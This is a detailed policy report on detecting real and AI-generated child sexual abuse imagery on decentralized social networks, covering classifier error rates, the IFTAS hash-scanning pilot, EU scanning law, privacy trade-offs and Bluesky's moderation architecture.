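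Investigators need to know whether an image is AI-generated because they have to work out whether each new image shows a child in danger now (Fortune, 2026). In August 2026 Google announced that it had begun tagging files in its NCMEC reports that are likely to be wholly or partly AI-generated. According to Brooks (2026), in *Expanding our AI tools and partnerships to combat CSAM*, the tag gives investigators context and is not a final ruling on whether the harm is real.

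C's moderator doesn't need the tag, because a realistic sexual image of a child should be removed and reported to NCMEC whether or not AI made it.

### Published error rates for classifiers

Vendors often publish only one or two of the three numbers that describe a classifier's performance. Recall is the share of abusive images that the classifier flags, the false positive rate is the share of harmless images that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged images that are abusive.

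The most quoted figures are for the classifier made by Thorn, the child-safety nonprofit. The European Commission's *Report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025) repeats Thorn's statement that the classifier can be set to 99% precision, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate". The statement comes from a Thorn announcement in May 2021, before image generators were in wide use, and covers known and new material together. The precision figure also doesn't carry over to a social network, because precision depends on how common abusive files are in the test. Both percentages can be correct only if at least 9% of the test files were abusive, a far larger share than any ordinary server receives.

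The Commission's report also gives figures from Yubo, a social app for young people, which said its moderators took no action on 20% of its automatic flags in 2023 and 13% in 2024. Those flags cover both new CSAM and grooming (adults approaching children for sexual purposes). Grooming made up 3,742 of the 4,484 cases Yubo identified in 2024, so the 13% mostly reflects flagged conversations.

*STRIKE* (2026), a survey of cybercrime, reports that machine-learning detection of CSAM is between 70% and 85% accurate, but it doesn't name a test set. Accuracy, the share of all files judged correctly, is also a poor measure for something as rare as CSAM. If 43 files in a million are abusive, a program that never flags anything is 99.996% accurate.

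Researchers have published proper error rates for an easier task, which is deciding whether a picture contains a child at all. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) tested ways of removing pictures of children from the data used to train image generators. CISPA, a German research centre for information security, says the researchers tried more than twenty methods. The best ones did as follows:

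| Method | Test set | Child images found | Other images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B, image only | CC3M-10k (captioned web images) | 87.9% | 10.9% |
| LLaVA-7B, image and caption | CC3M-10k | 93.9% | 35.0% |
| Amazon Rekognition, image only | LAION-Face-2k (pictures of faces) | 86.1% | 7.1% |
| Amazon Rekognition with DeepSeek-V3, image and caption | LAION-Face-2k | 92.4% | 13.3% |

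Even the lowest error rate here would wrongly flag about 71,000 of every million pictures without children. A CSAM classifier has a narrower target and should produce far fewer false alarms, but these results are a reason for caution about judging age from a picture. Adding captions found more of the children but also wrongly flagged more pictures without them.

Nobody seems to have published an error rate for detecting newly generated abuse images. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* that no standardized test set of CSAM exists because accessing the data is illegal. Researchers therefore test on harmless stand-ins, and Mai and colleagues describe it as an open problem whether those results carry over to real threats.

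British regulation won't fill the gap soon. Ofcom can require a service to use detection technology, but only technology accredited against minimum standards. Under the draft of Ofcom's *Minimum Standards of Accuracy in the Detection of Terrorism and CSEA Content* (2026), assessors score the quality of the developer's evidence, and the technology needs at least 80 out of 100 points for performance metrics. Those metrics must include the false positive rate, but the draft sets no maximum for it. According to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026), Ofcom also decided against mandatory independent testing. The UK government published final standards under the same title as the draft on 4 September 2026. An administrator comparing two accredited classifiers might still not know which one makes fewer mistakes.

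### One million files

Suppose a server receives a million files, 43 of them abusive, and its classifier finds 95% of abusive files and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. The classifier would correctly flag about 41 files and miss two, but it would also flag about 1,000 harmless files. About 4% of the flagged files would be abusive.

The classifier in this example is good. The trouble is that abusive files are so rare that a tiny error rate on everything else swamps them. The same classifier looks quite different as the share of abusive files changes:

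| Abusive files per million | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 (Microsoft's figure for 2023 and 2024) | 2.6 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 43 | 41 | 1,000 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 999 | 49% |
| 94,000 | 89,300 | 906 | 99% |

The 43 comes from a pilot in which IFTAS scanned media for volunteer-run servers and counted matches with known material, which hash matching would already have caught. Finding images that no database holds requires a classifier. The rate of new synthetic images on the Fediverse is unknown, but it's probably close to zero on most servers and much higher on a few. The Microsoft figure, which the Commission calculated from the company's own reports, is similarly limited because it includes only what Microsoft identified.

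An administrator can raise the threshold so that the classifier flags only the images it scores highest. If that cut the false positive rate to 0.01% and recall to 70%, there would be 30 correct alarms and 100 false ones. Nearly a quarter of the alarms would then be correct, but the server would miss 13 abusive files instead of two. Amazon deliberately set an over-inclusive threshold, and nearly all its training-data reports to NCMEC were false positives. The Commission says all five companies that reported to it combine several detection technologies to improve accuracy.

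### Signs that AI made an image

Detectors of AI-made images are also classifiers, trained to tell generated pictures from photographs. CameraForensics' *Detecting AI CSAM* (2025), a blog post from a company that sells image-analysis tools to investigators, says new models appear faster than anyone can perfectly train a detector against them. The company gives no error rate, and neither does Google for its tagging system. Brooks reports that Google's system marked about 50,000 files as likely AI-generated in 30 days, roughly 6% of those it analysed.

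That would be about 830,000 files. If the system wrongly tagged only 1% of the files that AI had not touched, about 8,000 of the 50,000 tags would be wrong, nearly one in six. A wrong tag could lead an investigator to give a real child lower priority, so Google is right not to treat the tag as conclusive. Human judgement isn't a firm check either, because the obvious mistakes that help analysts spot AI-generated images are getting rarer. The IWF's analysts label an image as AI-generated when it contains such mistakes or the victim says it is, among other grounds, according to Euronews' *‘Infinite violations’: AI fuels surge in extreme child abuse imagery, report finds* (2026).

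Two other signs depend on whoever made the image generator:

- **Provenance metadata** is a record of where a file came from and how somebody edited it. Under C2PA, an open standard that Microsoft helped to found, the software that makes the file signs this record cryptographically, so later tampering breaks the signature. Young and colleagues stress that a valid signature does not prove that the content is true. Its value depends on how far the reader trusts the signer.
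- **A watermark** is a pattern in the image itself. An invisible one makes slight changes that people can't see, and a matching decoder reads it, often recovering a number that leads to the provenance record. Some watermarks survive ordinary editing, and others are meant to break when anyone changes the file. Developers may restrict who can use the decoder.

Either sign is good evidence, and Young and colleagues consider the two together the most promising route to high confidence. Their absence means very little, because many generators add neither, and Mai and colleagues report that people who share AI-generated images rarely disclose how they made them. Research is also mixed on whether watermarks persist after someone modifies a model. Young and colleagues also warn about attempts to make authentic media look synthetic, which is another reason for a moderator not to dismiss an image because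 a tool labels it AI-generated.

Watermarks help the police more than moderators. Mai and colleagues point out that a watermarked file on a seized device shows which model produced it, which can help separate people who made images from those who only downloaded them. On C, the moderator may learn from a watermark that AI made Ana's picture, but still has to decide whether it is abusive.

### Accounts, links and reports

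Behaviour is often the better clue for a new image, because it doesn't depend on recognizing the picture. In the Tech Coalition's survey, 34 of 57 companies said they identified suspicious accounts or behaviour linked to child exploitation, and 22 had technology built for the purpose. In 2025, 31 companies shared nearly a million signals through Lantern, the coalition's signal-sharing programme. These contributed to action against 31,504 accounts and 27,646 web addresses, but only 17,778 pieces of content. In one case, the payments company Block used signals from a Meta investigation to find 18 accounts connected to suspected sales or purchases of CSAM.

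A Mastodon server has much less information. Server C can see what Ana posts and boosts, which links she shares and when complaints about her arrive. Only server A can see whether she opened other accounts from the same place. The closest equivalent to Lantern on the Fediverse is an advisory about an individual account, which FIRES allows but few programs can use so far.

C can make its classifier more useful by running it only on files from unfamiliar servers or reported accounts. Suppose this group has 50,000 of the million files and 20 of the 43 abusive ones. The classifier would raise about 19 correct alarms and 50 false ones, so more than a quarter of its alarms would be correct, instead of 4%. However, C would leave the other 23 abusive files unchecked.

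User reports can flag new images without any detection software, and the person reporting has usually seen the image and its context. The number of Tech Coalition members offering in-product reporting rose from 36 in 2024 to 46 in 2025. But reports come late, and people who went looking for the image won't file them.

### Who looks at the alarms

On most volunteer servers, the administrator checks the alarms. A server that receives 10,000 images a day reaches a million in 100 days, so with the figures above the administrator would look at about ten false alarms a day and a correct one every two or three days. That is a manageable number of clicks, but it is a lot to ask an unpaid person to do alone every day.

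The false alarms will probably include sexual pictures of consenting adults who look young, and family photographs of children in the bath or on a beach, so reviewing them means looking at strangers' private pictures. Reviewing the correct alarms is worse, because it exposes moderators to abuse imagery, and Kale and colleagues cite research linking such exposure with trauma and post-traumatic stress disorder. Some Fediverse moderators are already exhausted, and IFTAS forecast in its 2025 report that synthetic media would challenge human moderation in 2026.

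Companies can share this review work among trained staff and buy tools to shorten it. Thorn (2026) says its software classified more than 3.8 million files as suspected new CSAM in 2025. Reviewers still have to confirm those suspicions, and Thorn now offers labels that help them reach the most severe files sooner. Bluesky also uses outside classifiers.

A small server could skip the review and reject every flagged remote image. This would wrongly hide one harmless picture in a thousand, which is tolerable when the original stays up on its home server. But nobody would report the 41 abusive files, so no investigator would look for the children in them, and Ana could go on posting. Sending every flagged image to NCMEC without review would be worse, because about 96% of the reports would be false and some would accuse innocent people of a serious crime.

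### Why servers can't train their own classifier

An administrator who removes abusive images can't legally keep them to train a better filter. According to Kale and colleagues, who write mainly from an American perspective, the police and hotlines such as NCMEC and IWF may hold CSAM and train detection models on it, but the general public may do neither. Companies that develop or host AI can get hashes but generally can't keep the images or train on them. There are limited exceptions. In some cases, for example, these companies may be able to extract numerical summaries of material they find on their own platforms.

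The US duty to preserve reported material for a year doesn't change this, since its purpose is to keep evidence. Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets the government authorize approved organizations to test whether AI systems can produce such images, but the scheme isn't running yet, and it covers testing generators, not training filters. These restrictions are necessary, because offenders could run servers to qualify for any exception made for server operators. But they mean that good classifiers come from the few organizations with access to the material, such as Thorn, which trained its classifier partly on data from NCMEC's CyberTipline.

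Bin Zia and colleagues designed a system called FedMod to let servers build moderation models together without sharing their posts. It uses federated learning, in which each participant trains a model on its own data and shares only the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. FedMod works in a cycle, by default once a day:

1. Each administrator labels a few posts, and the server uses them to adjust a copy of an existing language model. In the tests each server trained on 128 labelled posts per task.
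2. The server looks for others with similar trending hashtags and picks some as partners, two in the main test.
3. The server requests its partners' parameters, averages them with its own and continues from the result.

The researchers tested this on 219,577 public posts from 50 Mastodon servers. They scored it by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1 and weights rare and common categories equally.

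| Task | Each server alone | FedMod |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Posts by bots | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Posts that need a content warning | 0.53 | 0.58 |

FedMod beat the separate models on all three tasks, with very little labelling. The labels for harmful posts came from Perspective, an automated scoring service, not from administrators, so 0.71 measures agreement with another program. In another test, a quarter of the servers had their labels reversed. The remaining servers did worse than before but still better than they did alone. When half the servers had reversed labels, the others did better alone, and the authors acknowledge that malicious servers could try to exploit this. FedMod had not yet been deployed with real administrators.

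FedMod has been tested only on text, not on images, and it doesn't solve the legal problem. Servers using FedMod don't have to share posts, but each one still needs its own labelled examples, and possessing those examples is a crime. The rates also differ widely, since Perspective marked 7.48% of the posts as harmful, roughly 1,700 times the rate of 43 in a million. FedMod seems more promising for detecting behaviour, such as bot activity or the text that accompanies illegal images, because volunteers can lawfully collect examples of it.

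### The four test cases

| | Content classifier | AI detector, watermark or provenance | Accounts, links and reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known photograph | Can catch a copy too altered for a hash match | Adds little | Can lead to the account's other images |
| Generated image | May flag it on arrival; no published error rate | May show that AI made it | May justify a closer look before any report |
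| Altered photograph of an adult | Can detect nudity, not lack of consent | May show the alteration, not lack of consent | The woman's own report is the best evidence |
| Drawing | May miss it if the training images were photographs | Makes no difference to the law | The source server's record is the best clue |

A classifier helps most with newly generated images. If C has one, it can hide the picture within seconds of its arrival, hours or days before an analyst hashes it. The classifier can assess each new image that Ana generates, which a hash list can't do. Nobody will know how often it would miss such images until somebody tests one on this material.

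Software can't tell whether the adult in the altered photograph agreed to it, which determines whether the image is lawful or abusive. Matching her face wouldn't show whether she agreed either, and Mai and colleagues find that existing guidance doesn't specify how closely an image must resemble a person to count as identifying her. They also cite research in which people's judgements of identity differed from software's similarity scores. C's moderator needs to hear from the woman or from somebody who knows her.

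## Scanning on behalf of volunteer-run servers

Most volunteer administrators can't get a hash list, can't lawfully train a classifier, and shouldn't have to review abuse images alone. A shared service could do this work for many servers at once. IFTAS tried this for half a year, and Mastodon's developers are now making a second attempt with German public funding. The debate over whether the Fediverse needs such a service became heated in 2023 after a two-day study.

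### The Stanford study of 2023

In *Child Safety on Federated Social Media*, published in July 2023, Thiel and DiResta (2023) of the Stanford Internet Observatory, which researched abuse of online services, counted known CSAM on Mastodon. They followed public posts on the 25 largest servers they could access for two days. According to Euronews (2023), they ranked the servers by total users and submitted the media to PhotoDNA and to Google's SafeSearch, which estimates whether a picture is sexually explicit. They stored no media files and reported the matches to NCMEC.

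Sean Tilley's *Digesting the “Child Safety on Federated Social Media” Report*, published by We Distribute, summarizes the results. The researchers found 112 matches to known CSAM among about 325,000 posts, and a test run had produced its first match in about five minutes. They also found 554 sexually explicit items with hashtags or keywords common in child exploitation groups. The 20 most common hashtags of this kind appeared 713 times on posts with media and 1,217 times on text-only posts, which were mostly about grooming or trading material elsewhere.

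That is about 34 matches per 100,000 posts. (Tilley's article gives 0.08%, but its figures work out to 0.034%.) Thiel wrote that the matches were mainly on one Japanese server, which he did not name. A second test found that they had spread to other servers, and some matching posts came from large mainstream ones. Tilley blames Japanese law. In his account, servers that allowed computer-generated images of children ended up with photographs of real abuse and offers to groom children as well. This is plausible, but a two-day count can't show whether the computer-generated images came first.

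News outlets reported that Mastodon was "rife" with CSAM. Tilley objected that the study had found the material in an isolated corner of the network, and feared that the headlines would add to the harassment of its many queer users. But he didn't dispute the findings, and he came to agree with Thiel that defederating from Japanese servers "allows the damage to continue". Photographs of real abuse are illegal in Japan too, so Thiel thought better tools might get the big Japanese servers to remove at least those.

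Thiel also observed that servers did not consistently send Delete messages when they removed matching posts, but this finding is less certain. In the developers' forum thread *About Child Safety on Federated Social Media*, a commenter suggested that moderators had deleted whole accounts. As the commenter understood it, Mastodon then sends one message for the account, and that message doesn't appear in the live feed the researchers were reading. The servers may therefore have sent deletions that the researchers couldn't see.

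The researchers recommended a shared list of servers that host CSAM, filters that administrators could set for a whole server, automatic rewriting of incoming posts, better moderation tools, and built-in PhotoDNA checks with reports to NCMEC. They also suggested "attestation", in which a server would attach its hash check result to a post so that other servers needn't repeat the check. This would save a lot of duplicated work, but the receiving server would have to rely on the sender's result, and the servers that most need checking are the least trustworthy.

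There were practical objections to built-in PhotoDNA. Microsoft gives access only to organizations it has vetted, and Tilley doubted that its service could handle requests from thousands of servers. NCMEC might also receive many reports about the same picture, so he suggested that a third party could combine them before passing them on. Others on the forum worried about centralization, and one participant replied that if the community didn't want central moderation, it had to propose an equally effective alternative.

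### IFTAS's pilot

IFTAS decided to be the third party. Moderators had consistently ranked help with CSAM among their greatest needs, and IFTAS (2023) planned one service that would spare servers from each solving the same problem. It called this the Content Classification Service and based it on Safer, Thorn's commercial scanning software. According to the *Content Classification System Post Mortem* and earlier IFTAS announcements, it worked like this:

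1. A user on a participating server wrote or interacted with a post, and Mastodon sent the post to IFTAS through a webhook, an automatic message that one program sends another when something happens.
2. IFTAS discarded the post if it had no media. Otherwise it fetched the files and hashed them.
3. The software compared the hashes with a broad range of databases, some from child-protection hotlines and some from commercial providers.
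4. A person at IFTAS reviewed every match or near match.
5. If the file was reportable, IFTAS reported it to NCMEC, kept the evidence for law enforcement and notified the server.

The service didn't delete anything. Emelia Smith, who designed FIRES and worked on the pilot, explained on Hachyderm as thisismissem that the team worried about false positives and believed moderators should control their own servers. An administrator who received a notification could still remove the file without having to judge it or write the report.

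IFTAS's *Content Classification System Post Mortem* reports results from eight services with roughly 450,000 accounts in total, of which 30,000 were active each month. The smallest service had fewer than ten accounts and the largest more than 100,000. Over 26 weeks, the services sent 3.9 million posts, just under 40% of which had media. The software hashed 99.665% of the 1.86 million media files and checked them for matches. IFTAS reported 80 files to NCMEC in 53 reports, or 4.29 per 100,000 media files.

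The 80 is a minimum, because the reviewers didn't report some matches that they lacked the expertise to classify, and IFTAS doesn't say how many. The rate seems to have been steady, since IFTAS's *January 2025 Update* (2025) had already put it at four per 100,000 after a little over a million files. There were only a handful of false positives, and most came from the commercial databases. IFTAS found the hotlines' databases far more effective and would have dropped some of the others if the pilot had continued.

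Some people had opened accounts to sell abuse images, or to advertise them before moving to an encrypted service, apparently because they thought Mastodon couldn't detect this activity. Moderators would have struggled to find these accounts, since buyers don't report sellers.

The pilot's rate was about 2 per 100,000 posts, compared with Stanford's 34. Part of the gap may come from which posts were counted. If every post in the Stanford sample had media, the pilot's rate should be based on its 1.55 million media posts, which shrinks the gap from about 17 times to about 7. The rest probably reflects the choice of servers. Stanford took the biggest, including Japanese ones, while IFTAS took servers whose administrators cared enough to ask for scanning.

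### Why no AI-generated images turned up

All the matched files showed real victims, and none was drawn, AI-generated or otherwise fictional. The eight servers may still have held synthetic material. Hash matching misses any image that isn't in a database, so the pilot would have counted Ana's generated image as clean.

The result is weak evidence even about the AI-generated images that databases did hold. Such images made up about 1% of what IWF and NCMEC recorded in recent years. If they had also made up 1% of known abuse images on the eight servers, the 80 reported files would have included fewer than one on average, with a 45% chance of including none. The AI-generated share was probably lower, since the databases had been collecting photographs for years before image generators existed.

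Stanford's researchers also looked at the text around the images and found signs of computer-generated CSAM there. That category could include drawings and older computer graphics, so it isn't a count of AI images. Still, the finding suggests that hashtags and captions can point to material that a hash check misses.

To find new synthetic images, IFTAS would have needed a classifier, and people to review its false alarms.

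### How many copies are on the network?

IFTAS estimated that if the pilot's numbers held across the network's 1.6 billion posts, the network contained "many tens of thousands" of copies of known CSAM, and probably significantly more.

The arithmetic is easy to check. Eighty files in 3.9 million posts is 20.5 per million, and 1,600 million posts at that rate contain about 33,000 files. "Many" is a little generous, but the order of magnitude follows. Whether it describes the real network depends on several assumptions:

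- The sample is small. If each of the 53 reports was a separate event, chance alone could put the figure anywhere from about 24,000 to 42,000.
- The eight servers have to resemble the rest. IFTAS thinks they were better than average, because offenders look for weakly moderated servers. Stanford's rate would give about 550,000 files, but that is a poor guide too, since most of its matches came from one server. Neither study measured how much of the network's traffic comes from servers like that one.
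- The pilot caught images as they arrived, while the 1.6 billion posts go back years. Moderators will have removed some of the images since, which lowers the estimate.
- A post and a copy are different things. If the 1.6 billion counts each post once, at its home server, the 33,000 files are originals, and other servers may hold several copies of each. This raises the estimate, perhaps by a lot.

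A reasonable guess is therefore that tens of thousands of known images were posted, though the true number could be much higher or lower. This estimate excludes images that nobody had hashed.

### Why the pilot closed

The pilot ended because IFTAS ran out of money. In January 2025, IFTAS described the service as its most expensive project. It had enough money to keep everything running until the end of April, and a year-end community appeal had added one month of that funding. When IFTAS announced the first working version of the service, it had raised just over $2,000 in direct community donations that year. Two grant applications were still under review.

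On 3 March 2025 IFTAS (2025) listed its scanning service as discontinued, along with FediCheck, its tool for applying blocklists. The newsletter Fediverse Report attributed the closures to IFTAS's failure to find structural funding. It called them a double blow because servers lost both the scanning and an organization they trusted to coordinate them. IFTAS finished its reviews, deleted everything except the evidence it had to keep for a year, and saved the code in case it could start again.

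The pilot handled about 62 files per active user in half a year. At that rate, a service for the whole Fediverse, with its 1.1 million monthly active users, would handle about 140 million files a year and produce about 5,900 matches, or 16 a day. A small paid team could review that many, and would do it much better than thousands of volunteers who each see one match a year.

### What an administrator can use in late 2026

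IFTAS now lists about a dozen detection options and warns that most providers restrict access and expect administrators to sign legal agreements.

| Option | What it checks | Who handles a match | Main difficulty for a small server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image Intercept | Uploads sent to IWF's service | The server | Approval, and uncertain fit with Fediverse software |
| Cloudflare's tool | Files that pass through Cloudflare's cache | The server, after Cloudflare blocks the address | Only for Cloudflare customers |
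| HMA with Coop | Whatever the server sends it | The server | Installation, and access to hash lists |
| Mastodon's planned service | Posts from servers that opt in | Not yet settled | Due by mid-2027 |

Image Intercept, IWF's lookup service, checks images and videos using PhotoDNA, cryptographic hashes and a method from the company Videntifier. The pilot's eight servers together sent about 310,000 files a month, so one free allowance of a million checks would have covered them all.

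Image Intercept's match rate in 2025 was about 30 times the pilot's, which probably reflects its users more than the Fediverse. Platforms with a known problem have the most reason to sign up. One user is Zupimages, an image host whose owner told IWF that authorities had suspended the site over CSAM. IWF built the tool to check uploads, but much of the media on a small Mastodon server comes from other servers. IFTAS had asked how eligibility and cost would affect volunteer-run services, but its list of options doesn't cover either.

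**Cloudflare** runs a content delivery network whose customers can switch on CSAM scanning in their settings. Under its *CSAM Scanning Tool*, the company compares files served through its cache with lists from NCMEC and other bodies. If it finds a match, it tries to block the file's web address and emails the customer, at most once a day. The customer still has to delete the file, preserve evidence and file any report the law requires. A customer who thinks the match is wrong can ask for a review.

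Cloudflare's scanning tool used to require credentials from NCMEC. Cloudflare's *Fight CSAM More Easily Than Ever* (2025) announced that a verified email address was now enough. According to INHOPE, the international association of reporting hotlines, the change let operators outside the United States use the tool, and Cloudflare itself now sends matches to NCMEC as third-party reports. Truong's *A simpler path to a safer Internet* reports that monthly adoption rose by 1,600% after the change but gives no absolute numbers.

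This is by far the easiest option for an administrator who already uses Cloudflare. However, the tool can miss files in storage that nobody has opened, because they never enter the cache. If server A uses the tool, the block should also stop other servers from fetching Ana's picture from A's address. But servers usually fetch within moments, so most will probably have their copies before the block.

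HMA (hasher-matcher-actioner) is Meta's free program for hashing files and matching them against lists. ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a nonprofit launched in February 2025 with $28 million, now runs the HMA support sessions that the Tech Coalition used to hold. ROOST has also released a free program for people to review what the software has flagged. ROOST's *Coop 1.0* describes a system that a platform can run on its own machines and that sends reports directly to NCMEC. The system can blur images, show them in grey, and mute videos.

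A server that runs these programs still needs hash lists, which most volunteers can't get. Fediverse servers also can't easily connect to these programs. Smith led a session on this problem in April 2026, and FediForum's *Separating Moderation Tooling from Open Social Software* (2026) records her view that tools need a standard way to get data out of Fediverse software and send decisions back. Mastodon's webhooks don't help servers that run other software.

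None of these suppliers has solved the lack of published error rates either. On 10 November 2026, ROOST announced independent research into the accuracy of CSAM detection tools, led by Rebecca Portnoff, one of the researchers who described the legal obstacles to building a standard test set. If the research succeeds, administrators could compare tools for the first time.

### Mastodon and Bonfire's detection service

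In April 2026 Mastodon announced a €614,000 agreement with Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, which funds open software. Mastodon's *Sovereign Tech Agency funding* describes five projects, including automated content detection. For that project, the developers will build a working example of a service that scans for spam, illegal material and other abuse, and an open protocol that lets any server connect to it. Servers have to opt in, and their administrators can run the scanner themselves or share one with other servers. Work was due to begin in late 2026 and finish by the end of June 2027.

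The service will be a Fediverse Auxiliary Service Provider (FASP), an outside service that servers connect to through a standard interface. Mastodon has set aside €90,000 for other projects that adopt the new interfaces. Bonfire, which makes community software for the Fediverse, joined in September. Bonfire's *Building shared infrastructure for the Fediverse* (2026) adds that communities should know what a service scans and who runs it, that detection should flag posts for human review rather than act on its own, and that servers should be able to switch providers easily.

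The money pays for developers, but neither announcement says who will pay the reviewers or sign the agreements for hash lists. The reviewers and agreements made IFTAS's service useful, but IFTAS couldn't afford to continue it. Bonfire asks readers how to fund such services sustainably and suggests IFTAS as a possible provider.

Mastodon's shared storage for remote media, another of the five projects, could matter as much. It is being built so that servers needn't each keep a copy. If B, C and D used the same storage, one hash check would cover all three, and deleting Ana's picture once would remove it for all of them. Part of the Fediverse would then have nearly the same power to remove images as a central platform. Whoever ran the storage would also hold every illegal file that any of those servers had fetched.

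### The privacy objection

Critics of shared scanning point out that everything passes through one scanner, which was true of the pilot. Smith confirmed that IFTAS processed followers-only posts and posts addressed only to the people mentioned, because Mastodon's webhooks don't distinguish between kinds of post. Excluding private posts would have weakened the service considerably, since moderators rarely see them.

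Another objection is that some of those posts are private communications. Smith disagreed, arguing that Mastodon doesn't encrypt messages end to end and that anyone with an image's web address can open it, so people who want privacy should use something else. A lawyer in the same discussion replied that telephone calls and text messages aren't end-to-end encrypted either. The lawyer's argument is stronger. Someone who writes to one friend expects only that friend to read the message, and an administrator's ability to see it in the database doesn't mean the writer has agreed to have it sent to another organization. The objection is much weaker for public posts, because anyone can already read them.

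The lawyer also doubted that scanning was necessary, since a provider isn't liable for images it doesn't know about. But attackers can make a provider aware of an image. IFTAS knows of several cases in which people uploaded CSAM to a server to traumatize its moderators or to report the server to the police immediately. An administrator who finds the file before then is in a far better position.

European law then adds a requirement. The ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of electronic messages, so a messaging provider in the EU needs a special exemption to scan them voluntarily for CSAM. The exemption has been unstable:

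- It lapsed on 3 April 2026. The previous month, according to the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* (2026), members had rejected an extension by 311 votes to 228, with 92 abstentions. The digital-rights network EDRi criticized governments for refusing to move on safeguards, and EDRi's *Did the EU Parliament really vote not to protect children online?* (2026) describes what the exemption allows as mass scanning of private messages.
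- The Council approved a new version on 23 July, as CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* (2026) reports.
- The new version expires on 3 April 2028, according to CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection* (2026). If Mastodon's service arrives on time, it will have about nine months under these rules.

The European Parliament and Council's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026) also requires a provider to assess the privacy risks and consult the data-protection authority before scanning, tell users clearly that it scans, keep the data no longer than 12 months, and publish a yearly report that includes error rates. A person must confirm any newly discovered material before the provider reports it. The regulation gives webmail and messaging services as examples. A social network whose direct messages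 are ordinary posts doesn't closely match either, so it isn't obvious which Fediverse servers the regulation covers. A volunteer with 48 active users would find the paperwork daunting, but a shared service could prepare most of it once for everybody.

The exemption covers only child sexual abuse. For this reason, a former employee of an INHOPE hotline criticized vague talk of scanning for "illegal" material in the forum thread *Federated Auxiliary Service Providers*. The former employee also urged administrators to explain the procedure to users before they start scanning. Mastodon's plan mentions spam and illegal materials together. Scanning public posts for both may be fine, but a server that scanned private messages for spam couldn't rely on this exemption.

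False positives are another concern. Tilley pointed out that people can construct harmless pictures whose hashes match those of other images, and a forum participant imagined someone sending such a picture to a victim. If the service reported matches automatically, the victim could be reported to the police. Human review mostly addresses this risk, and the pilot, which used human review, saw only a handful of false positives in 1.86 million files. Review would be a weaker safeguard if the service added a classifier, which would raise far more false alarms.

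Finally, a scanner built for one list can use another. Tilley notes that Microsoft and Facebook have also used PhotoDNA against violent extremist content, a much less clearly defined category than CSAM. Sexton (2026), the IWF's chief technology officer, argues in *Separating fact from fiction* that detection technologies can't facilitate mass surveillance. He is right that a hash check can't read a conversation, since it only reports whether a file resembles one on the list. But his claim is too strong, because the people who control the list decide what the check looks for. Bonfire's demand that servers be able to audit a service and leave it is a better safeguard than trust in the technology.

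Supporters of shared scanning have ways to limit the intrusion, but none is complete. If scanning is opt-in, no server has to join, but the administrator decides for the users. Someone on server A who messages a friend on server B may not know that B scans its messages. Self-hosting keeps the files with the administrator who already has them, but brings back the problems of installation and access to lists.

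The third option is for C to hash each picture itself and submit only the hash, so that no outsider sees an image unless it matches. This seems the best design for known material, even though researchers have reconstructed rough images from some kinds of hash. It is the most private version of shared scanning, but it does the least about new synthetic abuse, because a classifier needs the picture itself and a service that receives only hashes can't recognize a newly generated image.

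Mastodon also plans to add end-to-end encryption for private messages during 2027. Server-side scanners could not read those messages, and the EU exemption wouldn't apply to them. This would settle much of the privacy dispute, but it would hide sales like those IFTAS found, and user reports would become the main way to discover them.

### The four test cases

Shared scanning helps most with the known photograph. If C takes part in a service like the pilot, the matching, review, evidence handling and reporting all happen outside C, and its moderator only has to remove the file and suspend Ana's account. If B and D also take part, one reviewer's decision could apply to all three.

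A shared hash check would miss the generated image just as C's own check would, but a shared service could help other servers find it sooner once it is reported. If a user on B reports the image and the service's reviewer confirms that it is abusive, the service could hash it and check C's and D's files the same day, without waiting for an official list. The EU regulation expressly allows providers to keep data to create a hash of reliably identified CSAM. Nobody seems to have built this for the Fediverse yet, and it would need trained reviewers, since a mistake would affect every participating server at once.

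IFTAS had planned to extend its scanning service to non-consensual intimate imagery but closed before it could. A shared service could check public posts for an altered photograph of an adult if it had the photograph's hash. An EU server couldn't use the exemption to search private messages for the photograph, because the exemption doesn't cover abuse of adults.

In the case of the drawing, one scanner could serve both server A in Japan and server B in Britain only if it let each server choose which categories to match.

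## Bluesky and Nostr: other ways to decentralize moderation

A Mastodon administrator hosts accounts, stores copies of other servers' posts, shows them to users and moderates them. Bluesky, a Twitter-like network with 41.41 million users at the end of 2025, splits these jobs among separate services, so the party that stores an image may have no control over who sees it. Nostr has no default moderator.

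### The parts of the AT Protocol

Bluesky runs on the Authenticated Transfer Protocol, or AT Protocol. The official guide, AT Protocol's *Moderation*, treats "speech" and "reach" as separate layers. The speech layer lets people publish nearly anything, and the reach layer determines how far it spreads. Five kinds of service are involved:

- A personal data server stores a user's account, posts and image files. Users can move to another data server and keep their identity.
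- A relay collects new posts from many data servers into one public stream. It passes on the text and a reference to each image, but not the image itself.
- An AppView indexes the stream and answers requests from apps. It usually also runs a content delivery network, which fetches images from data servers and keeps copies.
- A client app is what the user opens. Its developer chooses a default AppView and can make some moderation compulsory.
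- A labeler attaches labels to posts and accounts. Some describe the content, such as "porn" or "threat", and others are instructions, such as "hide" or "takedown".

Bryan Newbold, a protocol engineer at Bluesky, explains in *AT Moderation Architecture* that no single organization should control moderation across the whole network, but that Bluesky's own machines should not become a haven for abuse. He expects the operators of data servers and relays to obey local law and otherwise mostly leave moderation to labelers and apps. The services have quite different powers over an image that Ana posts:

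| Service | What it can do | Who is affected |
|---|---|---|
| Data server | Delete the file or suspend Ana's account | Users of every app, though cached copies may remain |
| Relay | Stop passing on Ana's posts, or refuse her whole data server | Every service that relies on that relay |
| AppView | Withhold the post and clear its cached copy of the image | Users of every app that relies on that AppView |
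| Client app | Make a labeler compulsory | Its own users |
| Labeler | Label the post, including for takedown | Users of apps that apply its labels |

Only the data server can delete the original. Labelers "can't remove content from anywhere", according to Fraser, the founder of Blacksky, a community that runs its own services on the protocol. A takedown label can come close to removal, because an app can ask its AppView to leave out everything with that label.

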